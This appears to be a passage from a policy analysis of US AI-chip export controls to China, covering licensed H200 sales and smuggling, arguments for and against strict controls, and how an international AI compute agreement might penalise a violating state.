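Licensed sales should reduce smuggling, because a company that can order chips openly has less reason to pay a smuggler's premium. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies sought permission for 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the US government approved about a quarter. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, and an MI325X does about a third more. The approved chips would therefore supply at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate of all compute smuggled through 2025.

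Few of the licensed H200s seem to have reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been "very few shipments" under the licenses, according to SCMP's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals have therefore hardly tested whether legal supply reduces smuggling. A drop in black-market prices after large deliveries would be good evidence that it does. Even with large deliveries, the plan's 25% fee to the US government would leave smugglers some room to undercut legal H200s, and Chinese buyers could still get the better Blackwell chips only by smuggling or renting them.

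### Who gains from strict controls?

Supporters of strict controls care more about what China does with the chips than about how many are smuggled. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms, account for 272,000, or 31%, of the chips the government approved. Few of the approved chips seem to have been delivered.

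In a letter opposing the H200 decision, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that total computing power will continue to drive AI progress. It cited the disputed report that DeepSeek relies on smuggled chips. If true, the report supports the claim that China lacks good alternatives, but it also shows that a determined buyer can get around the controls.

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had proposed a moving limit that July, after the government let H20 sales resume. Under his proposal, American companies could sell chips slightly better than the best China mass-produces, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. They could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much they couldn't get at home. But it is hard to know what China can make. Moolenaar assumed that SMIC would produce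 only about 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, whereas Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 805,000, because the company also had a stock of TSMC dies.

Nvidia and other critics argue that controls speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. A company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead and adapts its software to Huawei's chips, and then has less reason to switch back. Kessler made a related case for selling H200s, saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." The argument is weak over the next year or two because Huawei is short of memory and manufacturing capacity, which more orders can't quickly fix. It is stronger over a decade because guaranteed customers make new factories easier to finance.

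The Chinese government rejects the controls. An embassy spokesperson told Gerut that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security and that its measures harm global supply chains. Reselling the chips is not a crime in China, so American penalties fall mostly on sellers and middlemen, and buyers in China face little legal risk there.

### When the violator is a state

An agreement between governments would have to rely on other penalties, because no court can imprison a state or easily collect a fine from one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it would allow sabotage or military attacks on AI facilities. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states, with or without a treaty, deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project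 that seeks a decisive lead. If chips needed regular licenses to run, a regulator could also refuse to renew the licenses, but this would not stop hidden chips that lack the licensing system.

The American strategist Fred Iklé warned in 1961 that detecting an arms-control violation does not by itself deter one, because the violator also considers how others will respond. The condition for a state therefore needs another factor:

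chance of detection × chance of a response × penalty > gain.

Making a penalty more certain once diversion is detected can do more to deter it than improving inspections. If diversion has a 95% chance of being detected but detection leads to a penalty only 20% of the time, the overall chance of a penalty is 19%. That chance rises to 40% if detection falls to 50% but leads to a penalty 80% of the time.

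Penalties can come long after a violation is found. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and told the Security Council, which called on the country to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear program in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test. This problem would be worse for an AI agreement, because the United States and China are the most likely owners of a large hidden project and each can veto a Council resolution.

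Other governments may also hesitate to punish a violator because doing so hurts them too, as the dispute over rare earths showed. Military action risks war, and a violator who doubts that anyone would take that risk may not be deterred by the threat, even if inspectors know where the hidden data center is.

The threat most governments could carry out is to stop observing the limits themselves. In Plan A's scenario, the open projects have about 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one, so a cheater would have good reason to fear their return to full speed. But carrying out the threat would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and it would come too late if the hidden project had already produced a decisive system.

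Governments could save time by agreeing on some penalties in advance. For example, a state that could not account for 5,000 chips within 30 days might automatically lose new chip deliveries until it explained the gap. This penalty would matter less to a state that makes its own chips. False alarms would also trigger automatic penalties, so governments would probably accept them only if they were mild and easy to reverse.
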